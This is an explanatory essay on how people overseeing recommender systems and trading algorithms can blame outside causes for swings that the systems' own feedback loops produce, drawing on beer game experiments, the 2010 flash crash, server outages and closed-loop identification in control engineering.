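# Overseers of AI systems mistaking system-generated behaviour for external causes

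## Feedback loops, and what counts as blaming the wrong cause

People who steer a system can make it swing up and down, and may then blame the swings on something outside it. A hotel shower is about the simplest case. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) describes a tired guest who finds the water freezing, turns up the hot, finds it still cold and turns it up some more. The water becomes pleasant, the guest steps in, and a second later jumps out scalded. Enough hot water was already on its way through the pipes when the guest last turned the tap. The guest was scalded because they ignored the supply line, Sterman's term for corrections that someone has made but whose effects have not yet arrived.

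When a shower turns painfully hot or cold, hardly anyone mistakes the cause, because the change comes within seconds of their own hand turning the tap. Sterman argues that business rarely offers such good conditions for learning, because events move slowly, cause and effect are hard to make out, and managers may have left the job before the results of their decisions come in. In Sterman's experiments with a simulated supply chain, players blamed their customers for large swings that their own ordering had produced. The question here is whether people who oversee AI systems make the same mistake, especially with content recommendation systems and algorithms that trade in financial markets.

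### Internal causes, external causes and drift

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a system's outputs change the conditions or data it later responds to. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) take their vocabulary from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An open-loop system turns inputs into outputs, while in a closed-loop system the outputs also come back in as inputs. Retraining a model on new data does not by itself close a loop. When a weather service refits its forecasting model every month, the loop stays open because the old model's forecasts don't affect the new measurements. When a bank refits its lending model every month, the loop is closed because the bank gets repayment data only from people it lent to, and the old model's outputs affected who received loans.

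An internal (endogenous) cause lies inside the system, or in the loop between the system and its surroundings. An external (exogenous) cause would have occurred whatever the system did. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not the hospital uses a model. But a model that sorts patients by urgency may alter the pattern in which they arrive. And when a model flags certain patients as likely to be readmitted, staff may follow up with them, and fewer of them come back. An analyst who saw the readmission figures but didn't know about the follow-up could easily conclude that the patients had become healthier.

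All of these are cases of drift, a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. Drift caused by a model's own predictions is called performative drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes it from intrinsic drift, which has other causes, and notes that both can occur in one system at the same time. Two cases of drift with similar statistical signatures may need fundamentally different responses, according to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). Retraining on the latest data is a sensible response to an ageing population, but if the model helped to produce those data, retraining on them may just continue the feedback loop.

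Whether a cause is internal depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Sterman notes that a single firm tends to see itself as small and market conditions as given, even though the combined investment of all such firms produces the glut that ruins their profits. By the definition above, the glut is internal to the industry but external to any one small firm, because it would have happened whatever that firm did. The same holds for many similar trading algorithms, none of them large, that all sell on the same signal. Someone responsible for just one of them makes no error in blaming the market, but a regulator responsible for the whole market would.

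### The loop in a recommender

A recommender system chooses which videos, articles or products each user of a platform sees. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the usual design in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. The system learns from logs of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item. It ranks the candidate items by this estimate and shows the user the top ones. The system then logs how users react, and the next model learns from those logs.

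Two biases distort the click data in this loop. Users can click only on what the system showed them, so an item with no clicks may be unwanted or just unseen (exposure bias). Items near the top of a list also get more attention than their relevance warrants (position bias). Suppose a few cooking videos get some lucky early clicks. They move up the ranking and collect more clicks because of their new position. The next model, trained on those clicks, predicts more interest in cooking and ranks the videos higher still. After several rounds, the platform's charts appear to show growing demand for cooking videos. Some of that demand may be real, but the log doesn't record what people would have clicked on if the system had shown them something else.

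The users may change too. Pagan and colleagues distinguish feedback loops that change people's actual opinions, as the news they read can do, from loops that change only the measurements. The time a user spends on a kind of content depends on how much of it the system offers, even if the user's interests never change. When an overseer sees viewing time rise, the cause could therefore be a taste the user already had, a taste the recommender created, or only an increase in how much of that content the system offered.

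### The loop in a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm reads prices and volumes and sends orders, which move the price. On average, the price moves with the square root of the volume traded, so an order four times as large moves it about twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect using Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018, which identify the trader behind each order. Traders usually send a large order in slices. When the researchers shuffled the identifiers, so that each reconstructed order combined slices from unrelated traders, the same law held. They conclude that this effect on the price is essentially mechanical and does not depend on what the buyer knows.

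Much of economic theory holds instead that a purchase moves the price because it reveals information. The dispute affects what counts as an internal cause. If trades mostly reveal news, the price would have moved anyway, and the algorithm only made it move sooner. If Maitrier and colleagues are right, part of the price that an algorithm reads is the effect of its own trades.

The loop can run through volume as well as price. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". An investor had set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index using an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported from the regulators' findings that the algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and resell within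 seconds, then began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, according to the regulators' account quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm treated a busy market as one with plenty of buyers, so these trades would count as volume and lead it to sell more.

### Who is watching, and what they see

An overseer is a person, team or AI agent responsible for monitoring a deployed system and deciding how to respond when its behaviour changes. The British rules in *Resilience of Trading Systems* require both the trader in charge of a trading algorithm and a risk function to monitor it in real time. If a firm sets up a separate risk function for this purpose, it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's judgement. Alerts must reach these monitors within five seconds of the event, and they need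 a procedure for responding, including an orderly withdrawal from the market. For recommender systems, oversight varies by company. Typically, engineers are on call, and analysts and product managers follow dashboards of clicks, viewing time and prediction error, with alerts when a figure leaves its usual range. They also read user reports.

These instruments are good for detecting that something has changed, but they can leave the cause unclear. An alert that an algorithm is selling unusually fast is equally consistent with a market that is falling by itself and one that the algorithm is pushing down. A dashboard of clicks plots the same clicks that the recommender influences and learns from. User reports can miss a problem when the people affected stop using the product. Pagan and colleagues give the example of non-native speakers abandoning speech recognition products that work badly for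 them. The company then collects data only from native speakers, and the next model may work even worse for non-native speakers. Presumably the complaints stop as well, so the problem would seem to have gone away to anyone reading them.

### Triggers and amplifiers

The examples so far have mostly treated internal and external causes separately, but real changes often have both. One is the trigger, which starts the change, and the other is the amplifier, a feedback loop that enlarges or prolongs it.

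Computer engineers have worked out this distinction most carefully, in studying outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds sends the request again, up to five times. For ten minutes the clients send fifteen requests a second, and then the rate drops back to five. When the server's queue has room for 150 requests, it stays overwhelmed for the remaining half hour of the simulation, even though it can handle twice the normal rate.

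When the queue is full with 150 requests and the system handles ten a second, a new request waits fifteen seconds. Clients give up long before then and send their requests again. Each request can be attempted up to six times, so five requests a second can become thirty. When the researchers cut the queue to 35 places, the longest wait fell to three and a half seconds, which was short enough that clients didn't give up, and the same surge did no lasting harm.

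Engineers call an outage that outlasts its trigger a metastable failure. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations and found that repeated requests had sustained more than half of those in public incident reports. Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea, locate the root cause in "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger" (quoted by Brooker, 2021, on an engineering blog). They reason that many different triggers can lead to the same collapse, so repairing the loop prevents more future outages than repairing any one trigger. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2012), Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, similarly distinguished between triggers of the financial crisis, such as trouble in subprime mortgages, and vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in the financial system that spread and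 magnified the shock.

Calling the loop the root cause is a choice about what to fix. The surge was still a cause, because the outage would not have happened without it. An engineer who blames the surge is right about why the outage began when it did, but wrong about why it went on for another half hour. One therefore has to specify whether the question is about a change's onset, size or duration before asking whether its cause was internal.

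In Sterman's model of a manufacturer, customer orders rise by 20 per cent and stay there. Making the goods takes eight weeks, so stocks run down in the meantime and the firm has to rebuild them. About four weeks after the rise, it is therefore starting production at a rate more than 42 per cent above the old level. Customers account for the 20 per cent, and the rest comes from the firm's own correction. But an internal cause need not be anybody's fault, since Sterman shows that, with such delays, even clever managers cannot avoid some overshoot.

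The flash crash also had a mixture of causes. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the market was already under stress from the European debt crisis before the large sale began. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) hold that drift in realistic settings is rarely purely internal. They model the data at each step as a weighted mixture of the population's response to the model and a process that the model does not affect. The weight gives the share of each within one step, but the shares become harder to separate over several steps because each retrained model learns from data that contain both. For the server, a percentage split would mean very little, because removing either the surge or the retries would have prevented the long outage.

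### What has to be shown

External misattribution means explaining by an external cause a change that had mainly an internal one. To count a case as an instance of it, one has to show three things:

1. The change was mainly internal.
2. The overseer believed that it was external.
3. The belief was an error and not an excuse made for the public.

Strictly, showing that an overseer believed an explanation also shows that it wasn't an excuse. Sincerity is listed separately because so much of the evidence consists of public statements, which are weak evidence of belief.

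Showing that a change was internal requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Isaacs and colleagues could do this by changing the queue and rerunning the simulation. The operator of a live system can use a randomised perturbation, a small, deliberate random change to the system's outputs whose later effects can be traced. "Mainly" should apply to whatever the overseer was trying to explain. If the question was why the outage lasted so long, the fact that a real surge started it does not justify blaming the surge for its length.

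The best evidence of what an overseer believed is what they said before anyone knew the cause, such as in a message in the on-call channel, a note on a ticket, or a forecast. Accounts written months afterwards mix in what people have learned since. An overseer who closed the ticket with "cause unknown" did not misattribute the behaviour, whatever else went wrong.

Overseers' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their words. A team that really thinks the public has developed a taste for cooking videos will commission more of them. A company that blames market conditions in its letter to shareholders while rewriting its trading algorithm probably knows the algorithm is at fault. Jay Forrester, who devised the supply-chain game that Sterman later used, wrote in 1961 that ordinary manufacturing and distribution practices can generate disturbances which companies often blame on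 outside conditions. That may well be right, but managers would blame outside conditions whether they were mistaken or covering themselves.

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake, internal misattribution, which is blaming the system for a change that came from outside. For example, a team might release a new ranking model just before a public holiday, see clicks fall, and withdraw it. If the holiday caused the fall, the team has discarded a good model and learned a false lesson about what makes a model bad. Overseers who learn to suspect their own system first will make fewer external misattributions and quite possibly more internal ones, so a fair test of any monitoring method has to count both.

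## The beer game experiments: players who blamed their customers

The Beer Distribution Game suits the study of blame because the experimenter fixes the customers' orders before play begins, and so knows whether those orders caused any swings in the players' stocks. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed games that students and executives had played over four years.

Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy from the retailer, each player orders from the next one up the chain, and the factory brews the beer. Each week every player receives a shipment, fills as much of the incoming order as stock allows, and decides how much to order. An order takes about a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs its holder $0.50 a week, and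 each case owed but not delivered costs $1.00. Each player puts a dollar into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it.

Everyone starts with 12 cases, and four cases a week pass along the chain. In week 5 the customers raise their weekly orders from four cases to eight and keep them there. Only the retailer sees the customers' orders, by turning over a card each week. Each of the other players sees orders only from the next player down the chain. The players may not confer, although they sit side by side and can see how much beer the others are holding.

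Sterman collected 48 games. The players kept their accounts by hand, and Sterman dropped the games with large bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The dropped games tended to be slightly more erratic, so the results probably make the players look a little better than they were.

The customers changed their orders only once, but the players' orders and stocks went through large cycles averaging 21 weeks. Stocks ran out along the chain, everyone ordered heavily, and then far too much beer arrived. Factory orders peaked around week 20 at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 cases when customers' orders had risen by only 4. Teams' costs were about ten times the lowest that Sterman could reach by simulating a simple ordering rule with the same limited information.

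### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players decide how much to order roughly like this:

Order = max(0, expected demand + a(S′ − stock − b × supply line))

The player starts from the number of cases they expect to ship, then adjusts it to correct their stock. Stock counts as negative when they owe beer. The fraction a is the share of a shortfall they try to make up in one week. The fraction b is the share of the supply line (beer ordered but not yet received) they take into account. The target, S′, is the stock they want plus b times the amount they want to have on order. The max is there because orders can't be negative.

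A player with b = 1 treats a case on order as if it were already on the shelf, while a player with b = 0 forgets each order until the beer arrives. Sterman compares the second player to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first one arrives.

Working through a few weeks by hand shows the difference. Suppose a player's orders always arrive three weeks later, and the player wants 12 cases in stock and tries to make up the whole shortfall each week (a = 1). In week 1 the incoming orders rise from four cases to eight and stay there, and the player correctly expects eight from then on. The target S′ is 12 cases with b = 0 and 28 with b = 1, because at eight cases a week another 16 should already be on the way when the player orders. Stock in the table is counted after the week's delivery has arrived and customers have taken their beer.

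| Week | b = 0: stock | b = 0: on the way | b = 0: new order | b = 1: stock | b = 1: on the way | b = 1: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
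| 9 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

The player with b = 0 goes wrong in week 3. The shelf is empty, but 28 cases will arrive over the next two weeks. Customers will take 16 of them, leaving 12, exactly the stock the player wants. An order of 8 would have been enough, but the player orders 20, then another 16 the week after, and by week 7 has 32 cases in stock. The player then stops ordering for four weeks, the shelf empties, and the cycle repeats. The player with b = 1 places one large order in week 1 and is back to normal by week 4.

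Most of Sterman's players were closer to b = 0. The average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. Sterman later published graphs of five games and challenged readers to pick out the one that was a simulation. In the simulation, all four positions followed the rule with the average values plus a little noise.

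Two of the factories in the 1987 analysis show how much depended on the individual player. On a team called Grizzly, the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20. The factory player, whose estimated b was 0, raised production orders from 4 to 50 in response and ended up with 69 cases in stock. On a team called Suds, the distributor was much more erratic and at one point ordered 50 cases in a week. But the Suds factory player took full account of the supply line, and the factory's production orders swung less than the distributor's orders.

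Neglecting the supply line is a mistake about how much to order. A player can over-order badly and still recognise afterwards that this caused the trouble, so evidence about whom players blamed has to come from what they said.

### What the players said

After each game, before revealing the cards, the experimenters asked the players to sketch what they thought the customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that started at four cases a week, rose to a peak between 12 and 40, and fell back to between 0 and 12. Factory and distributor players tended to draw the largest waves. Only a small fraction thought demand had been roughly constant.

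The players' comments matched their drawings. According to Sterman, most blamed the customers for ordering more and more beer and then losing interest just as it arrived. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and fewer still mentioned the delays. When the experimenters asked how they could have done better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand. Many were shocked when they saw the real orders, and some refused to believe them.

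Sterman calls this an open-loop explanation, meaning an account in which events arrive from outside and people's own actions play no part in producing them. Explaining events this way leads people to seek the wrong remedy. The player with b = 0 in the table already had a perfect forecast from week 1, and it did not help.

One strength of the debriefings as evidence of external misattribution is that the players probably meant what they said. Losing in front of their colleagues gave them a motive to make excuses, but if they had only been making excuses, they would not have been shocked to learn that the customers had been steady all along. They also made their drawings before they learned the answer, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

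Sterman estimates b to two decimal places for 44 people but reports blame only as "most", "many" and "few", without counts, which weakens the evidence. The experimenters also steered the conversation somewhat by asking players to draw customer demand. A player who drew a wave showed a false belief about what customers did, but not necessarily a belief that customers were the main cause of the team's losses. Asking an open question, such as "What went wrong?", before mentioning customers would have been a fairer test.

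### How much of this was a mistake?

Most of the players had never seen an order from the beer drinkers. The Suds factory player had watched incoming orders climb to 50 cases in a week. If that player had said that their customer was behaving wildly, they would have been right, because the factory's customer is the distributor. They would have been wrong only to suppose that the beer drinkers were behaving wildly too, an understandable guess for someone who couldn't see past the distributor.

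Whether the swings were internal also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. They were internal to the team as a whole, but for the factory player alone they came largely from the other three positions. The factory still caused some of the swings in its own orders, because a factory that runs out of beer leaves the distributor short, and a distributor who is short tends to order more.

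But the players did have a clue, because they had watched the orders coming in and their record sheets listed the orders they had placed. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, calculated from Sterman's data that the variance of orders grew by a factor of 1.77 from retailer to wholesaler, 1.96 from wholesaler to distributor and 1.60 from distributor to factory. So a typical factory player had turned a large swing into a larger one. That player might have reasoned that the distributor, who was playing by the same rules, had probably done the same to the wholesaler's orders, and so on down to customers whose demand had hardly changed.

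Few people seem to reason like this, and another of Sterman's exercises suggests why. In a paper-and-pencil test, 225 students at MIT's business school had to sketch the production of a firm whose orders rise by 10 per cent and stay there, and which takes four weeks to change its output. As in Sterman's model of a manufacturer, production has to rise above the new level of orders for a while to rebuild the stock, but only 44 per cent of the students drew it doing so. Someone who doesn't expect a firm's correction to overshoot will naturally mistake an overshoot in the orders they receive for a real surge in demand further down the chain.

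Retailers would make the best test, because they turned over the cards themselves and saw eight cases week after week. Any who blamed the customers did so despite having seen their orders. Sterman doesn't report the retailers' explanations separately, but seeing the orders did not make them play well. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) lists Sterman's costs by position. The average retailer spent $383, compared with a benchmark of $46. Wholesalers who ran out of beer caused some of that, but a retailer facing constant demand shouldn't do eight times worse than a simple rule unless their own decisions contributed.

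### Games where the information was complete

Sterman (1989) had also run an experiment with no hidden information and no teammates, reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*. Each of the 49 players, who included MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents, ran a simulated industry that makes capital equipment, such as machinery. Each period, the player decides only how much new equipment to order for the industry itself. Customers in the rest of the economy order 450 units a period, then 500 from the third period onwards. Every figure in the economy is on the screen, players can call up a graph of the whole history, and there is no time limit.

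This industry buys its equipment from itself. When a player orders machines to expand, the order joins the industry's existing backlog, which raises demand and at first makes the shortage worse. One typical player reacted to the extra 50 units of outside demand by ordering more and more equipment, until capacity had gone from 500 units to more than 1,600. By then the backlog had cleared and demand had collapsed.

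Another player, who had ordered nothing for decades of simulated time to clear a surplus, found capacity down to 570 units, with 60 more about to wear out. The player sensibly ordered 60 replacements. The remaining 510 units would have covered demand if it had stayed at 500, but the order itself raised demand to 560, and a second boom began.

Only four of the 49 players got the system back into balance before the end. The average score, which measures the gap between demand and capacity, was 31 times the best possible score, or about 23 times excluding one extreme player. In 27 of the 49 games, Sterman found no sign that the player accounted for equipment already on order. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the swings in the beer game, since people produce swings even when they can see all the information.

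It is harder to say whether these players blamed the wrong cause. Sterman simulated the average player's ordering rule in a version of the economy where new orders for equipment did not add to demand. The rule worked well there, and capacity settled quickly without any cycle. So people ordered as they might reasonably have done if demand had come entirely from outside. This is good evidence that they acted on an open-loop picture of the system, but weaker evidence of how they would have explained the result.

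Sterman reports that many players were surprised when they didn't receive all the equipment they had ordered, and again when demand fell just as they caught up with it, but he gives no counts here either. Players could also be surprised by demand without blaming outsiders for it. The screen showed the outside customers' orders at a steady 500, so anyone who blamed those customers would have had to ignore that number. A player might still have thought of "demand" as something that happened to the industry, without noticing how much of it came from their own orders, but Sterman would have had to ask players to find out.

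### Games where players knew the demand or saw each other's stocks

Croson and Donohue returned to the four-player chain but changed the game so that players could no longer blame customers. They remark that players of the traditional game often blame the swings on changes in demand that nobody had described to them. This agrees with Sterman's account, though neither gives figures. The excuse has some merit. In theory, even a perfectly rational player will amplify swings when demand is changing or its pattern is unknown, because each new order is a clue about future demand. If everyone knows the pattern and it never changes, the theory predicts that players will simply pass on the orders they receive.

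Croson and Donohue told 44 business students that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout the game. Orders became more variable from one position in the supply chain to the next in 27 of 33 comparisons. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by about 0.24 of a case on average, but an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03.

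Croson and Donohue then ran the game with another 44 students who could also see everyone's stocks and backlogs on a chart. Of these, 42 still neglected the supply line. But the variance of distributors' orders fell by about half and that of factories' orders by more than a third, while retailers' orders hardly changed. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped the players furthest from the customers anticipate what was coming. Missing information had apparently caused a fair part of the trouble at that end of the chain. The players who drew the biggest imaginary waves in customer demand in Sterman's debriefings were also distributors and factories, so their mistake was the most excusable.

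Croson and Donohue measured players' orders but did not ask anyone what had caused the swings. A player who had read on the board that customers never order more than 8 cases could not think that they suddenly wanted 40. The player could still blame bad luck, the other players or themselves. Blaming the other players would often have been fair. Turner and colleagues summarise later experiments that traced part of the instability to each player's uncertainty about what the others would do. Holding some extra stock as insurance against the others' mistakes made the chain steadier, although the players' own bad habits persisted.

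The evidence that players neglect the supply line is stronger than the evidence that they blame their customers. The neglect is among the best-supported findings in this field, with estimates for each player in several different games. The evidence for blame consists of Sterman's debriefings, some remarks about surprised players and a passing comment by Croson and Donohue. These sources agree, but none gives the proportion of players who blamed the customers. The strength of the ordering results does not justify writing that two-thirds or nine-tenths of people make the error of external misattribution.

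### Experience and practice

Turner and colleagues looked at records of 64 teams from ten years of beer games. Most of the players were ranchers, farm managers and conservation professionals, many with at least 15 years of experience. These players might be expected to do better because they manage real delays for a living, such as waiting years to find out whether a breeding decision was a good one. The researchers object to Sterman's method of selecting games because it left mostly the best teams. They instead recalculated every team's costs from its orders and dropped only the 20 teams whose accounts did not fit.

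The remaining teams spent about 23 times the benchmark on average, more than twice as much as Sterman's teams. The experienced managers' teams spent $4,988 on average, and teams made up mainly of undergraduates spent $3,623. There were only six undergraduate teams, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that experience helped. Croson and Donohue also ran their game with 16 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the beer game. Their swings were smaller than the students', but 15 of the 16 still gave too little weight to beer on order.

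Practice at the game itself does help. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor 20 times, with a computer in the other three positions. Their average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. At first they talked mainly about the latest order and their own stock, but by the end they mentioned the supply line about three times as often. In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the irrelevant numbers from the screen, and new players' costs averaged only 218 in their first game.

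So people can learn to attend to the supply line, and a less cluttered display helps. But it's not clear that these players learned anything about blame. The computer passed orders along the chain without exaggerating them, so the changes in demand that reached the distributor came from outside. These changes followed much the same pattern in every game, shifting only by a week or two, which made forecasting them useful. Fu and Gonzalez reasonably counted remarks about knowing that demand would soon rise as a sign of improved planning. Some of the improvement therefore came from better forecasting of customers, which Sterman's players had been wrong to ask for in their game.

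Paich and Sterman (1992) ran a more demanding test in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*. They had 122 MIT students, most of them in the business school, launch a new product in a simulated market five times, setting its price and the firm's production capacity each quarter for ten simulated years. Happy buyers tell their friends, so sales grow faster and faster until nearly everyone who wants the product has one, and then sales collapse. Low prices and rapid expansion by the firm bring in buyers sooner, which makes the boom steeper and the collapse worse. Paich and Sterman varied how strongly buyers influenced their friends and how soon the product needed replacing.

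On average, the students' profits rose from 13 per cent of what a simple rule of thumb would have earned in the first game to 63 per cent in the fifth. But they got no better at coping with the difficult markets, where word of mouth was strong and replacements were rare. They had learned roughly how big the market would be once it settled down, so they built factories to suit and paid less attention to incoming orders. This worked tolerably because the potential market was the same size in every game, which a manager moving from one real product to another could not count on.

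It seems quite possible to improve at running a system without recognising how one's own actions contribute to its behaviour. If so, a team's good record in overseeing a system would not show that its explanations of the system were right. These experiments also do not show whether teaching would help where practice did not. The debriefing after a beer game teaches players how delays and over-ordering create swings, and their astonishment suggests that it makes an impression. Testing whether the lesson lasts would require giving the same people an unfamiliar system some weeks later and asking them what had made it swing.

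Paich and Sterman came close to having data on whether players blamed the market or themselves. They told every student to keep a log during each game, recording their strategy and evaluating the results, and they graded the logs. One student began by planning to grow with the market, ended up setting a capacity target of five million units, and then watched sales collapse. The entries after that include "I got suckered", "Fire the CEO" and "This was humiliating". The first sounds like a complaint about the market, but the second sounds like self-blame, since the student was the CEO. Paich and Sterman used the logs to understand the students' strategies and did not count their explanations. Students who expect a grade have a reason to sound thoughtful about their mistakes, but a count would still have covered more than a hundred people writing during the game, in a market where the experimenters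 knew exactly how much of the boom each player had caused.

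## Why ordinary operating data cannot separate internal from external causes

Sterman knew what the customers in the beer game had really ordered, but the overseer of a live AI system usually has only the records the system produces as it runs. Even an overseer who is not inclined to blame outsiders can misidentify the cause from these records, because a feedback loop and an outside cause can produce exactly the same figures.

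### A cycle from one shock

Imagine a recommender that sometimes shows users more cooking videos than they want. Let x(t) be the surplus in week t, in percentage points of everything shown. An automatic update corrects the surplus every week, but the logs take a week to process, so each update works from the previous week's surplus:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1)

Here g is the fraction of the recorded surplus that each update removes. Suppose a television cooking contest pushes the surplus to 10 points in week 1, and nothing else happens afterwards.

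| Week | Surplus, g = 1 | Surplus, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −10 | −6 |
| 5 | −10 | −7.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | −10 | −1.5 |
| 11 | −10 | −3.8 |
| 12 | 0 | −2.6 |

With g = 1, the surplus is gone by week 3. But the next update uses the log for week 2, when the surplus was still 10, and subtracts another 10 points. Now there are too few cooking videos, and the same mistake happens in the other direction. The cycle repeats every six weeks indefinitely. With g = 0.8, each cycle is about half the size of the one before, and with g above 1, the cycles grow. With up-to-date logs, an update with g = 1 would have removed the surplus at once. The cycles occur because each update ignores corrections already made but not yet in the logs, just as players in the beer game ignore the supply line.

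The equation describes only updates that adjust the current setting by an error recorded under an earlier setting. If engineers instead refit a model from scratch on last month's logs, the model will be out of date, but it will have no earlier correction to repeat.

Real systems receive small shocks all the time, and with g = 0.8 these are enough to sustain an irregular cycle of a little over six weeks. If the shocks are independent, the surplus varies about twice as much as they do.

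An overseer who saw only the surplus could not distinguish this from a cycle in the public's interest in cooking. In the column for g = 1, the weekly changes in the surplus repeat the sequence 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10 points. If the system made no corrections and outside events changed the surplus by the same amounts, the record would be identical. More weeks of data wouldn't help, because the two records would match in every week.

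Most overseers could also look up the updates and subtract them. Subtracting works here because one point of correction changes the surplus by exactly one point. Usually the overseer would first have to find out how strongly the system's output affects whatever they are measuring, and the obvious way is to run a regression on past data.

### Regression inside a loop

Consider a video platform with a target for daily viewing time, which promotes extra videos when viewing falls short. Let y be the minutes per user above the target, u the number of promoted videos per user above the normal number, and v the combined effect of everything outside the system, such as the weather:

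y = a·u + v

u = −k·y

The overseer knows the platform's rule, which is to promote k extra videos for each minute that viewing falls below target, and wants to know a, the minutes of viewing that each extra video adds. Suppose a = 2 and k = 0.5, and v is the weather's effect on viewing in minutes. On a sunny day with v = −20, the platform promotes 5 extra videos, which add 10 minutes, so viewing ends the day 10 minutes below target. On a rainy day with v = 12, it promotes 3 fewer videos, which reduces viewing by 6 minutes, so viewing ends the day 6 minutes above target.

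Each promoted video adds two minutes of viewing, but an analyst who regresses y on u will conclude that it removes two, because every day lies exactly on the line y = −2u. This slope comes from inverting the platform's own rule, so it equals −1/k whatever a is. It would still be −2 if promotions did nothing, or if each one added an hour. Because the fit is perfect, the usual statistical checks would give the analyst no reason to doubt the result.

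The platform can solve the problem by adding a known random amount r to the number of promoted videos, so that u = −k·y + r. Solving the two equations together gives:

y = (a·r + v) / (1 + a·k)

u = (r − k·v) / (1 + a·k)

Since r has nothing to do with the weather, its covariance with y is a·var(r)/(1 + a·k), and its covariance with u is var(r)/(1 + a·k). Dividing the first by the second leaves a. For example, the platform might toss a coin each morning and set r to +1 or −1:

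| Outside effect, v | Coin toss, r | Promoted videos, u | Viewing, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | +1 | 5.5 | −9 |
| −20 | −1 | 4.5 | −11 |
| 20 | +1 | −4.5 | 11 |
| 20 | −1 | −5.5 | 9 |

On the two days with r = +1, the platform promoted one more video on average than on the other two days, and people watched two more minutes. This gives the correct value, a = 2. A plain regression of y on u over the same four days still gives −1.96, so the coin tosses help only if the analyst records and uses them.

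The table balances the weather perfectly, but real weather won't be so even. If v typically varies by 20 minutes, the error in the estimate after n days is about 40/√n, so reducing it to half a minute would take 6,400 days. Changing the promotions by 10 videos instead of 1 would cut this to 64 days but would be worse for users. A platform that tossed a separate coin for each user could finish much sooner.

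The estimate also gets worse as the system holds its target more closely. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) derive this result for this kind of estimate in general in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*. In the example, the error is proportional to 1 + a·k, the factor by which the platform's rule shrinks the effect of the weather.

### What control engineers found

Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, which means working out how a process responds from data recorded while a controller is steering it. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) already credits earlier writers with the finding that standard correlation methods return the inverse of the feedback. The problem remains a practical one because so much industrial data comes from normal operation, where switching off the controller would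 be expensive or dangerous.

*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a company that had this problem. In a continuous metal caster, a controller moves a valve to keep the molten metal in the mould at a steady height. To improve control, the company fitted models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller. The new controller worked very badly because the models had mostly captured the negative inverse of the old controller. Adding a test signal to the valve's position solved the problem. When the engineers kept only the data at the test signal's few frequencies, they obtained a model close to the theoretical one.

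According to Goodwin and colleagues, a plain regression tends towards the true response when deliberate variation dominates the disturbances, towards −1/k when the disturbances dominate, and towards a value in between otherwise. Those intermediate values can be as misleading as −1/k. If the video platform randomly varied its promotions by 10 videos while the weather moved viewing by 20 minutes, the regression would give exactly zero, and the analyst would conclude that promotions don't matter.

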